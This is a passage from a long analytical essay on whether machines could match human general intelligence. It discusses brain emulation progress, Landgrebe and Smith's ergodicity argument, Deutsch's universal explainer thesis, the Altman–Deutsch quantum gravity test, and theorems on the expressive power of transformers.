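In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) distinguish emulation from simulation more sharply than Chalmers does. They define a simulation as producing the right outputs by any means, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal causes as the original, at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on a person's diary could imitate her style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation of her brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

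To emulate a brain, researchers must record its activity while the animal is alive, map its wiring after death, and build a working model from both. Zanichelli and colleagues report the following progress.

| Animal | Wiring map | Neurons recorded at once | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm *C. elegans* | about ten complete maps | about half | reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body |
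| Fruit fly | complete maps of adult brains | tens of thousands | predict activity in circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | scans of whole brains, with tracing under way | about 80% | reproduce some eye control and responses to moving scenes |
| Mouse | one cubic millimetre of cortex | about 1% | imitate pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
| Human | about one cubic millimetre of cortex | small local samples | run at nearly full scale with highly simplified neurons |

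The human sample is less than a millionth of the brain, and researchers have fully checked the tracing of only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. But the cost of mapping has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish. Computing power is not the main obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a model of a mouse brain with simple neurons would need one or two terabytes of memory, only several times what the largest single graphics chip holds.

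The lack of data is a more serious problem. A wiring map shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect one another, and nobody can yet reliably infer a circuit's function from its structure. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording every neuron in a mammal's brain to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how structure relates to function in small animals, where researchers can measure both, and then applying this to larger brains. Researchers also don't know how much biological detail an emulation needs. Modelling neurons and synapses may be enough, or the model may also have to include hormones, supporting cells and individual proteins.

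Claims about flies grew bolder in 2026. The startup Eon Systems announced that it had connected an emulation of a complete fruit fly brain, with over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, to a simulated body that showed several behaviours. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the published code covered a brain model from earlier research but not the new part, which connects the brain to the body. In September, after the release of a new wiring map of the male fly's nervous system, people posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, found that most of the demonstrations whose source he could locate did not show a full loop from sensation to movement. The creator of one had admitted that the fly was overtrained on a single track of the game and could not play others.

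Lifelike behaviour is poor evidence of emulation, as an experiment with a deliberately absurd animal shows. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill (2026) describes how he and three colleagues connected the wiring of a roundworm to the simulated body of a fly. The worm's network received signals from the fly's senses, and a separate artificial network learned by trial and error to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's six legs. The creature walked very much like a fly, even though it was "biologically meaningless" because no real animal combines a worm's nervous system with a fly's body.

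This record gives Chalmers's second premise some support. The methods have improved greatly since 2008, and he allowed centuries for emulation to become possible. But the premise requires extrapolating from a worm with 302 neurons, which researchers still cannot emulate faithfully, to a human brain with about 10¹¹. The digital sphinx also suggests that matching human performance may not require emulation, since a trained network learned to walk without copying a fly's nervous system.

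### The objection from complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith hold that no amount of progress of this kind will ever be enough. They have defended this view in a book, and Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, answer its critics. They are strict materialists, so they do not appeal to a soul or to any non-physical ingredient of thought. Nor do they complain that computers are too slow. Their argument is about models:

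1. A computer can reproduce the behaviour of a system only by running an adequate mathematical model of it.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. Nobody can obtain an adequate mathematical model of a complex system.
4. So no computer will ever have general intelligence like that of humans.

A complex system, in their sense, exchanges energy with its surroundings and never reaches equilibrium. Its parts affect one another in ways that depend on context, and the range of states it can be in changes over time. They contrast such systems with ones whose behaviour people can describe with explicit equations.

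Landgrebe and Smith give three replies to the argument from the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. First, they correctly point out that the principle is a conjecture, and they add that modern physics doesn't support it, since physicists have good models mainly of artificial or highly idealised situations. Second, they note that running the simulation requires knowing the equations and the starting state. For a brain, this means specifying the forces on roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, their initial quantum state, and their surroundings. Third, they argue that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one possible history of that brain and would not predict the open world in which the brain has to act.

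The point about the starting state is a strong objection to copying a brain particle by particle. Deutsch himself notes that measurement cannot in general determine the state of a quantum system, so better instruments alone would not remove the difficulty. A program that simulates a given brain may exist mathematically even if no one could ever write it.

However, a brain's abilities do not depend on the exact state of its particles. Its molecules constantly collide at random, yet a person who can multiply at noon can still multiply at one o'clock. An emulation has to preserve whatever stays the same through these collisions. Zanichelli and colleagues hope that wiring, cell types and the properties of synapses will be enough. They may be wrong, but a brain has about a trillion times fewer synapses than particles, and we cannot tell from the number of particles which level of detail matters.

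### Ergodicity, and a gamble that most players lose

Landgrebe and Smith also give a mathematical reason why learning from past data should fail. It relies on the idea of ergodicity, which concerns whether one long history is a good guide to everything that could happen. Suppose that a system moves among its possible states in a way that leaves the overall probabilities unchanged. It is ergodic if those states do not split into separate regions that it never crosses between. More exactly, any set of states that the system never enters or leaves must have probability 0 or 1. The American mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in such a system the average of a quantity over a long enough time equals its average over all possible states. For a quantity *X* that varies with time *t*, this means:

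lim (*T* → ∞) (1/*T*) ∫₀ᵀ *X*(*t*) d*t* = E[*X*]

The left side is the average over one history followed for a very long time, and the right side is the average over all the histories that might have occurred. In a bottle of water at rest, for example, the share of time one molecule spends in the top half equals the share of all molecules that are there at any one moment. A process is non-ergodic with respect to some quantity if the two averages differ or if the long-run average does not exist.

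Landgrebe and Smith take an example from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round of a gamble, a fair coin toss multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average factor is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group of players grows by 5 per cent a round. But a player who wins as often as she loses multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 every two rounds, a loss of about 5 per cent per round (√0.9 ≈ 0.949).

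Suppose each player starts with $100. After two rounds, the four equally likely outcomes are $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average is $110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After a hundred rounds, the average is about $13,000, but a player with fifty wins and fifty losses has about 52 cents, and roughly 86 per cent of players have less than they started with. A few extremely lucky players account for the high average, so someone who used it to predict her own result would be badly wrong.

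The gamble shows that averages can mislead, but it does not show that a non-ergodic process is impossible to model. Two numbers and a coin toss describe this process completely, and they are enough to find a good strategy. A player who stakes only a quarter of her wealth each round multiplies it by 1.125 or 0.9, and with equal wins and losses her $100 grows to about $186 after a hundred rounds, even though she cannot predict any single toss. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is simple and say that real complex systems lack its regularity. If so, the difficulty for machines must come from some other feature of complex systems, not from non-ergodicity alone.

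### From errors in training to errors in the world

Landgrebe and Smith connect ergodicity with machine learning through two measures of error. Suppose that a program learns to diagnose rashes from photographs, and that each wrong diagnosis costs one point and each right one nothing. If it gets 20 of 1,000 known cases wrong, its average cost on them is 0.02. This is its empirical risk. Its true risk is the average cost to expect over all the cases that the same source could produce. In symbols, where ℓ is the cost of a prediction *f*(*x*) when the right answer is *y*:

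- empirical risk = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*), summed over the *n* known cases;
- true risk = E[ℓ(*f*(*x*), *y*)], averaged over the distribution from which the cases come.

Programmers can calculate the empirical risk, but users care about the true risk. Statistical learning theory gives conditions under which the two are likely to be close. One usual condition is that the known and future cases come from the same distribution. If a new virus causes a new kind of rash next year, the program's success on the old cases does not guarantee success on the new ones. Landgrebe and Smith hold that this problem always arises in human life. They argue that because people and their surroundings are complex and non-ergodic, a machine's training data will never have the same distribution as the situations in which it is later used.

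This argument confuses being non-ergodic with being hard to learn. Suppose someone picks one of two coins at random, one that lands heads 90 per cent of the time and one that lands tails 90 per cent of the time, and tosses it forever. The process is non-ergodic because the long-run share of heads is either 0.9 or 0.1, while the average over both possibilities is 0.5. Yet anyone who watches twenty tosses will almost certainly know which coin it is, and can then predict well. Conversely, a system can be ergodic over centuries but change so slowly that ten years of records are a poor guide to the next ten. Changes in the distribution harm a learner when it cannot anticipate or detect them, and anyone making this argument has to show, for each kind of task, that such changes occur and matter.

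When the distribution changes, the theory no longer guarantees that the program will do well, but the program won't necessarily do badly. Its performance depends on what changed and what it learned. For example, a program that had learned to recognise one hospital's camera would fail when the hospital bought a new one, but a program that had learned the shapes of rashes might still work.

### People live in the same world

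Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, examines the book version of the argument in detail. He points out that humans also have to cope with environments that complex systems produce, and that they do so with incomplete knowledge and frequent mistakes. People misunderstand puns and freeze in emergencies. Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but human drivers are not that reliable, and a machine would not need to be either to match them.

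Landgrebe and Smith grant in their 2026 paper that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without any preparation, and say that this is what they mean by intelligence. This concession seems to weaken their case. If strict materialism is true, some physical mechanism in the brain accounts for this success, and evolution and experience produced that mechanism through past events alone. So at least one kind of physical system shaped by past events can deal with new ones, and the fact that the world changes cannot by itself prevent machines from doing the same.

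People are also better prepared than the phrase "without any preparation" suggests. The physician who faces an unfamiliar illness still knows how infections spread and what fever does to the body, and these have not changed. Much of what looks new is a new combination of stable things, so a learner that picks them up can handle cases unlike any it has met. A general theorem about ergodic systems does not settle whether machines learn these stable things as well as people do, though critics may turn out to be right about particular training methods.

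### Matching a competence without predicting a brain

Landgrebe and Smith claim that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software, and that this requires a model that predicts the system's behaviour. Rapaport answers that most AI researchers are trying to reproduce cognition, not the brain. There is no generic human brain to copy, and human abilities vary widely, so a machine only has to fall within their range. It also doesn't have to predict human behaviour to match human ability, just as an apprentice can become as good a carpenter as her master without being able to predict where he will put the next nail.

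In a passage that Rapaport quotes from their book, Landgrebe and Smith argue more specifically that even an approximate model of a complex system must fail, because its results "will deviate exponentially from reality". Rapaport takes this as a hint that complete models would need too much computing time, but it reads more naturally as a claim that a tiny error in the starting state grows until the prediction is worthless. Weather forecasts have this problem, yet a model whose output no longer matches the actual weather still produces realistic weather, with fronts and showers in plausible places. Similarly, an emulated mathematician's thoughts might diverge from the original's while the emulation still proves theorems just as well, so the divergence would matter only to someone trying to predict the original's exact thoughts.

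Rapaport also argues that a model has to leave things out to be useful. A balloonist who tried to track every atom of the gas in the balloon would never take off. This shows that an incomplete model can be enough for some purposes, though not that any incomplete model is enough for general intelligence. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that every omission matters in a model of a mind. They observe that drugs and diseases that disturb only part of the brain's functioning can damage thought. But many other changes to a brain, such as the daily death of some of its cells, don't noticeably affect what a person can do.

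His other main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith use "cannot" in two senses. They give evidence that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems fully, and conclude that nobody ever could. To support the stronger claim, they cite the opinions of physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, but they offer no proof comparable to the one for the halting problem. The newer paper has the same ambiguity. In its abstract, they call general intelligence in machines "mathematically impossible", but they later write about models that people cannot obtain in practice. Practical difficulty might be enough to make them right about the next few centuries, but it does not show that machines could never have general intelligence.

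### Systems that nobody modelled

Engineers build today's most capable AI systems by setting up a network with adjustable numbers and letting a training procedure change the numbers until the outputs improve. They do not write equations for the system's behaviour. Natural selection likewise produced brains without using a model of anything. If machines can acquire abilities in these ways, the impossibility of writing equations for a mind would not rule out machines that match human abilities.

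Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is a huge implicit model, and they deny that any optimisation procedure designed by humans could produce an adequate one. Every program is a mathematical model in the sense that it computes some function, but their first premise concerns a model *of the system* whose behaviour the machine is to match. A program can match or beat people at a task without containing such a model. A chess program, for example, need not include a model of a grandmaster's brain. For trained systems, then, their argument depends entirely on the claim that training data can never prepare a machine for a changing world, and the points about particles and unknown equations are irrelevant.

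That claim also seems to assume that learning stops when training ends. A system that keeps learning while it is in use can adjust as its surroundings change, as people do, though it may adjust too slowly or learn the wrong lesson. Comparing one fixed training distribution with one later distribution does not account for such a system, or for artificial evolution that selects systems for how well they cope with change.

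Landgrebe and Smith make a testable prediction. They expect machines to fail if evaluators keep renewing their tests with non-ergodic data that was not in the training set, because machines cannot cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". (A token is a word or part of a word.) Taken literally, this means machines would fail almost at once, since most long passages that users type have never appeared before in exactly that form. A more plausible version is that machines will fail at new *kinds* of problem that people can solve. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the flaws they find in existing benchmarks do not show that the capability is absent, so the prediction has to be tested on new kinds of problem.

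## Deutsch's claim that all general minds have the same explanatory reach

Deutsch thinks people can solve new kinds of problems because of a single ability, which a mind either has or lacks. In his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he defines a universal explainer as an entity that can create and understand any explanation that any mind could understand. He holds that humans are universal explainers, and guesses that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) would be one too. On this view, an AGI would match human understanding and might think faster, but it could not understand anything that people with the same technology could not.

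### From the same hardware to the same understanding

The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch's reply has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Given enough time and memory, brains and computers can carry out the same computations.
2. People can overcome their limits of speed and memory with tools.
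3. If anything remained beyond human understanding even then, part of the world would be inexplicable.
4. No part of the world is inexplicable.
5. So humans can understand whatever any mind can understand.

In a podcast interview, Sana's *David Deutsch*, Deutsch points out that a person can imitate a universal Turing machine by mental arithmetic, so a brain can do at least as much as one. The claim that a brain can do no more depends on the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle. On tools, he likes the remark "My pencil and I are more clever than I," which he attributes to Einstein.

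In his 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, Deutsch argues that all thinking is computation and that any universal computer can emulate any other, so human brains can think whatever AGIs can once technology has equalised speed and memory. This argument leaves out the program. A laptop is computationally universal too, but it explains nothing while it runs a chess engine. Deutsch himself told Sana that brains, chess engines and language models are all the same as hardware and differ only in their programs. A universal explainer must therefore have the right program, and the universality of the hardware can't show that humans have it.

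In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Deutsch guessed that someone could install a human intellect in an ape's brain by making intricate changes to its neurons. But an unaltered ape still can't learn quantum theory. Similarly, a human brain might be able to run an alien's mind even though no human, using her existing mind, could learn what the alien knows.

She could also run the alien's program with pencil and paper. After some centuries she would have written out the alien's theory in symbols, but she might not understand any of it. Deutsch has noticed a mild version of this problem in his own understanding of Grover's algorithm, which lets a quantum computer search an unsorted list of a million items in about a thousand steps. He told Sana that he can follow the algorithm line by line and prove that it works, but has no intuition of why it does.

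### Would a limit on human understanding be supernatural?

The rest of the argument depends on the claim that the world is explicable. This could mean that some possible mind could explain everything in it, or that humans could. Rees can accept the first claim and deny the second. Chimpanzees can't understand quantum theory, but that doesn't make it supernatural, so a subject that humans can't understand need not be supernatural either. Deutsch compares belief in such subjects to the belief that people can't reach the top of Mount Olympus because gods live there. But Rees has an ordinary reason to suspect that human understanding has limits, since every other animal on Earth seems to have such limits.

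Deutsch's better argument is about method. When Patel asked whether he had a strong reason in principle to think that all interesting problems can be solved, Deutsch said no, and added that no experiment could refute his view. He argued instead that each particular claim of insolubility is a bad explanation, because anyone can make such a claim about anything. One could equally claim that a robot with a prepared script had replaced Patel a minute earlier. A claim that something is impossible is worth taking seriously only if it comes with an explanation of why.

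Logicians have given such an account for undecidable questions in mathematics. But Deutsch thinks even these limits would not stop us from understanding physics. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could calculate, physicists could still write it down and study its properties.

This is a good reason to keep working on problems that look hopeless, but it is weak evidence that people can solve them all. If humans could not understand some subject, they might also be unable to understand why. We could therefore lack a good explanation of the limit even if it existed.

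### The jump to universality

Deutsch's argument for this claim relies on what he calls the jump to universality, in which a small change to a system suddenly gives it unlimited range. Numerals are one of his examples. Writing very large numbers in Roman numerals requires new symbols or very long rows of Ms. If a digit's value depends on its position, ten symbols are enough to write any whole number compactly. Deutsch thinks that human thought began with a similar jump.

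Deutsch's unusual theory is that humans evolved the ability to explain things because it helped them copy complicated skills. He argues that our ancestors made fires and clothes for hundreds of thousands of years with hardly any innovation, so the benefits of innovation can't have driven the evolution of their brains. To copy someone who is cutting a groove in wood and gathering dry kindling, an observer has to guess what each action is for. On his account, people later used the same ability to make and correct guesses to explain stars and atoms.

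Patel objected that creativity might come in degrees. A cat that has never seen another cat open a door may climb onto a countertop and jump onto the handle. It seems to have made a guess and tested it. If cats have limited creativity, humans might have a less limited form of it. Deutsch replied that genes can contain very sophisticated programs for dealing with new surroundings. A wolf chasing a rabbit avoids trees in an arrangement it has never seen, but the next wolf would do the same because it has the same program. Telling a story about the wolf takes creativity, he said, even though storytelling is simpler in other ways.

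The history of science shows that human understanding extends far beyond anything our ancestors needed to survive, but not that it has no limit. We can prove that ten digits are enough for every number because we know the rules for using them. Deutsch says that nobody yet understands the program that makes people intelligent, so nobody can give a similar proof for minds.

### Finite memory and ideas too big to hold

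Unlike an ideal universal machine, human brains have limited memory, and people can't wipe them and start again. Inborn ways of perceiving or reasoning may also restrict every thought a person has. On memory, Deutsch can reply that people make more storage whenever they need it. He also told Patel that some of the mind's software may be genetic, but that this only means it is there at the start and doesn't prevent it from changing. If a person lacked special brain hardware, for mathematical insight for example, an artificial device that sent the same signals could substitute for it.

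That last reply works only by changing the person. If she needs the device to understand an idea, she could not understand that idea before she had the device. Deutsch can still count her as human once she has it, but his claim is then about what humans could become.

Extra storage may not be enough if understanding requires holding many things in mind at once. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Mathematicians understand why those cases cover every map, but nobody holds them all in mind at once. An explanation might have thousands of parts that make sense only together, and a person who reads about them one page at a time might never see how they fit.

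People often get around this by naming a complicated structure and then treating it as a single thing. A student who has learned what a group is, for example, no longer has to think through the definition each time she uses the word. Whether this always works is an open question. Sana asked Deutsch whether he thought everything reduces to a few dimensions. He said no, and that pencil, paper and computers solve the problem.

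Speed raises a similar difficulty. Deutsch acknowledges that a pure mathematician who thought ten times as fast would get ten times as much thinking done, but says that humans can have fast computers too. But today a fast computer speeds up a person's calculations much more than her thoughts. Until people can connect such hardware closely to their brains, machines could have a large practical advantage, even if Deutsch is right that humans and machines could eventually understand the same things.

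### Patel's challenge from human differences

If everyone is a universal explainer, everyone should be able to understand what the cleverest people understand. Patel doubted that everyone could. He cited a national literacy survey in which 21 to 24 per cent of American adults scored at the lowest level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether these adults could learn quantum computing.

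Deutsch said that all people have the same explanatory reach, except those with severe brain defects, who are far fewer than 24 per cent. He attributed differences in what people understand to what they have learned and what they want. A friend of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work, though nothing about his brain prevents him. Some of Deutsch's own relatives, forced to emigrate, quickly learned languages that they had never wanted to speak. People from a culture without modern science would have to learn more than a language, but he thinks they could do it.

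Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families. He said that their IQ scores correlate at about 0.8, roughly the same as scores from testing the same person on two different days. This is easy to explain if genes affect the brain's capacities. Deutsch suggested instead that adoptive parents might unknowingly respond to some feature of a child's appearance in a way that affects the child's IQ. Identical twins would share the feature and so get similar treatment.

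This suggestion seems to fail Deutsch's own standard for explanations, because he did not say what the feature is or how it works, and an unknown feature could account for almost any result. But he doesn't need it to reconcile his claim with twin studies. Those studies measure how people score after ordinary lives, and genes could affect the scores through speed, memory or interest without making any idea permanently impossible for someone to understand. Deutsch allows for differences in speed and memory.

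This defence makes his claim less useful for comparing people with machines. A person will never understand an idea that would take her ten thousand years of study to master. If a machine could master it in a week, the machine would be better at understanding in every way that matters in practice, even if both had the same reach in principle.

### Cognitive closure and mysteries

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gave the sort of account that Deutsch asks for. A mind is cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to grasp that property. McGinn argues that humans are closed to whatever property of the brain gives rise to consciousness, because introspection doesn't reveal the brain and the senses show it only as an object in space. Reasoning from what the senses show leads only to more properties of that sort.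 He holds that the missing property is natural, so it would be unfair to accuse him of believing in the supernatural.

His account of reasoning is the weak point. Physicists came up with fields, curved space-time and quantum states, none of which is much like anything people see. Deutsch, following the philosopher Karl Popper, holds that scientists guess their theories and then test them, rather than deriving them from observation. If so, the senses don't obviously limit which concepts people can invent, though they may limit which theories people can test.

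The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people have some idea how to approach, from mysteries, which remain as obscure as when someone first raised them. He argues that the inborn structure that lets a child learn a human language so quickly also restricts which languages she can learn that way, and he expects our ability to form scientific theories to have limits for the same reason. Rats can learn many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns follow the prime numbers. Dennett replied to such arguments that animals can't even understand the questions they can't answer, whereas people understand the questions that Chomsky and McGinn think they can't answer. This is a real difference, but being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it.

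If McGinn or Chomsky is right, Deutsch is wrong that no mind can surpass ours in kind. A machine that formed concepts differently might understand things that no human could. This would not rule out parity, which requires only that machines do at least as well as people. A machine with the same limits as ours would meet that standard.

Closure could still make such a machine harder to build. People might be unable to understand how general intelligence works, in which case nobody could design an AGI from a theory of it. Engineers would have to find the program without understanding it, as natural selection did.

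### Why better imitation might not lead there

In Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, a recorded talk, Deutsch calls AGI inevitable but very hard, and denies that progress in AI is progress in AGI. These views are consistent because he thinks a universal computer could run an AGI program, but nobody knows what that program is. If the ability to explain doesn't come in degrees, a chatbot that fools judges for an hour isn't necessarily closer to having it than one that fools them for a minute, just as a longer row of Ms in Roman numerals is no closer to place value. Deutsch finds language models useful, and told Sana that he writes perhaps twice as fast with them, but he considers them almost the opposite of an AGI.

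Deutsch also thinks that training a program to meet a testable objective is the wrong way to build an AGI. He says that every improvement in chess programs since Turing designed one in 1948 has come from confining the search more narrowly to promising moves. An AGI could change its objective. It might give up a winning position for a more interesting one, or invent a different game.

However, Deutsch's own account of human evolution counts against both arguments. Natural selection has a fixed criterion, leaving descendants, yet it produced people who choose their own aims and sometimes decide not to have children. So the objective engineers use to select a program need not become the program's own. Deutsch also argues that the ability natural selection favoured in our ancestors was better imitation.

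Deutsch could answer that our ancestors had to learn from a few examples, which forced them to guess at purposes, while a language model has so much text to copy that it may not need to. He agreed when one of Sana's interviewers suggested that understanding an explanation reduces the number of examples a learner needs. This is a reason to doubt that training on vast amounts of text will produce an explainer, but it does not rule that out.

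### The quantum gravity test

On 24 September 2025, Deutsch accepted that a language model might one day convince him. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was in Berlin to receive an award from the publisher Axel Springer. According to telecomlive's *Would that be enough to convince you*, Axel Springer's Mathias Döpfner asked Altman about his favourite book, *The Beginning of Infinity*, and then surprised him with a live link to Deutsch in Oxford.

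Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model, GPT-8, worked out quantum gravity, the missing theory that would reconcile quantum mechanics with general relativity. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* quotes Altman as saying that the model "could tell you its story of how it did it", including why it had decided to work on that problem. Altman asked whether this would be enough. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* reports that Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes."

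The story is essential to the test. The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story* quotes Deutsch as saying that we know people are general intelligences "by telling their story", and that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations. A model that solved quantum gravity because a user told it to would not have shown that it could choose a problem. It might also make up a convincing story afterwards, so judges would need to check the story against a record of the model's attempts and mistakes.

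Windows Central objects that a model could solve quantum gravity and still be poor at other subjects. Deutsch's answer depends on the jump to universality, the idea that a mind can explain either everything or nothing. On that view, one clear case of explanation is enough to show that a mind can explain everything. If explanatory ability instead comes in degrees or in separate pieces, Windows Central is right and solving quantum gravity would show much less. Failing to solve it would prove little, since no human has solved it either.

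Deutsch told Sana that the sign of AGI would be in a theory of what general intelligence is, not in a machine. This is compatible with his answer to Altman if he was telling Sana how researchers could see an AGI coming, and Altman how they could recognise one that already existed. But if GPT-8 passed after more training of the present kind, Deutsch would have to admit that such training had led to an AGI. He was still defending the equality of humans and AGIs in an interview that Audible (2026) dates to February 2026, while discussing his view that AGIs will pose no greater risk than humans.

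Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also emphasises the choice of questions. In Observer's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026), he says that formulating the right questions and hypotheses distinguishes great scientists from good ones. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, describes what Hassabis calls the Einstein test, in which a model must rediscover relativity from only the evidence available to Einstein. Albergotti thinks today's models probably could not. This test is easier to judge than Altman's, because physicists already know the answer and have checked it by experiment. A fair trial would need a model that had learned nothing from later physics, and there may not be enough text from before 1905 to train a capable one.

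## What neural networks can represent

The expressive power of a type of system is the range of functions or computations it can represent, whether or not it can learn them. A language model could rediscover relativity, for example, only if some network of its kind, with some setting of its adjustable numbers, could carry out the necessary computation. If neural networks had too little expressive power, no amount of training would enable them to match humans. Mathematicians have proved theorems about the expressive power of simple networks and, later, of the networks behind language models.

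### Building a curve from ramps

A unit in a neural network multiplies each input by an adjustable weight, adds up the results and a constant, and applies a fixed function σ to the total. One common σ is the ramp, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers alone. A network with a single layer of *k* units outputs a weighted sum of their results, where *x* is the list of inputs:

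*g*(*x*) = *c*₁σ(*a*₁·*x* + *b*₁) + … + *cₖ*σ(*aₖ*·*x* + *bₖ*)

According to the universal approximation theorem, for any continuous function *f* on a bounded region that includes its edges, and any margin of error, however small, some network of this form stays within that margin of *f* throughout the region. George Cybenko published a proof in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. Later work showed that a continuous σ is suitable exactly when it is not a polynomial. If σ were *x*³, for example, a sum of a million units would still be at most a cubic, whose graph turns at most twice.

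Ten ramps can approximate the curve *x*² between 0 and 1. The first starts at 0 and rises with a slope of 0.1. The other nine start at 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and each adds 0.2 to the slope. Their sum is a chain of ten straight segments that meets the curve at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on, and stays within 0.0025 of it in between. A hundred segments would make the largest error a hundred times smaller. Ramps with other slopes, including negative ones, can approximate any continuous curve in the same way. The theorem extends this to functions of many inputs.

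The theorem sets no limit on how many units a network may need. A grid with ten points along each of a hundred inputs has 10¹⁰⁰ points. A network that fitted an irregular function by storing a value for each point would be little better than Block's giant table of conversations. Functions with more structure can need far fewer units.

The theorem also guarantees nothing outside the chosen region. At *x* = 10, the ten ramps add up to 18.1, while *x*² is 100. Nor does it show that any training procedure would find suitable weights from examples. Landgrebe and Smith raise these points, and add that a changing, non-ergodic world may not supply a fixed function to approximate. But they accept that the theorem shows "representational capacity is not the bottleneck". Karl Weierstrass proved in 1885 that polynomials of unlimited degree can also approximate every continuous function on a bounded region,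 so this capacity alone does not show that a system could do science.

### A transformer that imitates a Turing machine

The networks in the theorem take a fixed number of inputs, whereas a person who knows how to add can sum a list of any length. Transformers, the networks behind language models, can in principle process text of any length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how they work. The network represents each token by a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes a weighted average of information from other positions into each list, and then a small network of ramps processes each list separately. After the last layer, a language model produces one new token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text.

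Pérez, Marinković and Barceló (2019), in *On the Turing Completeness of Modern Neural Network Architectures*, proved that transformers are Turing complete, which means that they can solve whatever Turing machines can. For any Turing machine, they construct a transformer whose successive outputs record the machine's state and the symbol under its head. To produce the next output, the transformer works in three stages:

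1. It applies the machine's table to the current state and symbol, which gives the new state, the symbol to write and the direction to move.
2. It uses attention to add up all the moves so far, which gives the square that the head is now on.
3. It finds the last time the head was on that square and copies the symbol that the machine wrote there.

After the machine that adds one to 1011 has made four moves right and one left, its head is on the fourth square. The head was last there at the fourth step, when it wrote a 1, so the transformer copies that 1. The transformer needs no separate tape because it can reconstruct the tape from its own earlier outputs.

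The proof assumes unlimited precision, because the network has to store the numbers that label the squares and steps exactly, and these keep growing as the machine runs. Real models use 16- or 32-bit numbers. Pérez and colleagues point out that with fixed precision their transformers are no longer Turing complete. The proof also assumes that attention can pick out a single position and ignore the rest, while attention in real models gives every position some weight.

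### What a transformer can do without writing anything down

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) makes the more realistic assumption that precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which gives enough bits to number every position in the text. It proves that a transformer with this precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰ if it must answer immediately, without writing any intermediate steps.

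TC⁰ is the class of problems that can be solved by circuits of fixed depth whose number of gates grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The gates compute "and", "or", "not" and "majority", which outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain in which each gate uses the output of the one before. Because this depth is the same for inputs of every length, the circuits can perform many operations in parallel but only a fixed number in sequence. Engineers can train transformers on vast amounts of text because chips can process all the positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel design will have similar limits.

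### Five cups and *n* swaps

Suppose a magician sets out five cups in the order ABCDE and then repeatedly swaps two of them. Swapping the first and second cups gives BACDE, then swapping the second and third gives BCADE, and then swapping the first and fifth gives ECADB. A transformer reads a list of *n* such swaps and has to report the final order.

A transformer can easily track the order of five cups through a list of swaps if it is allowed to write down the order after each swap. Each step then depends only on the last order it wrote and the next swap. Five cups have 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, so a table of 1,200 entries covers every case. The transformer needs *n* written steps for *n* swaps, and the same small network works for any *n*.

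Without written steps, the network has to finish within its fixed number of layers. It could merge the swaps in pairs, combining the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then merge the results in pairs, and so on. That takes ten rounds for 1,024 swaps and twenty for about a million. The number of rounds grows slowly, but for a long enough list it exceeds the number of layers and this method fails.

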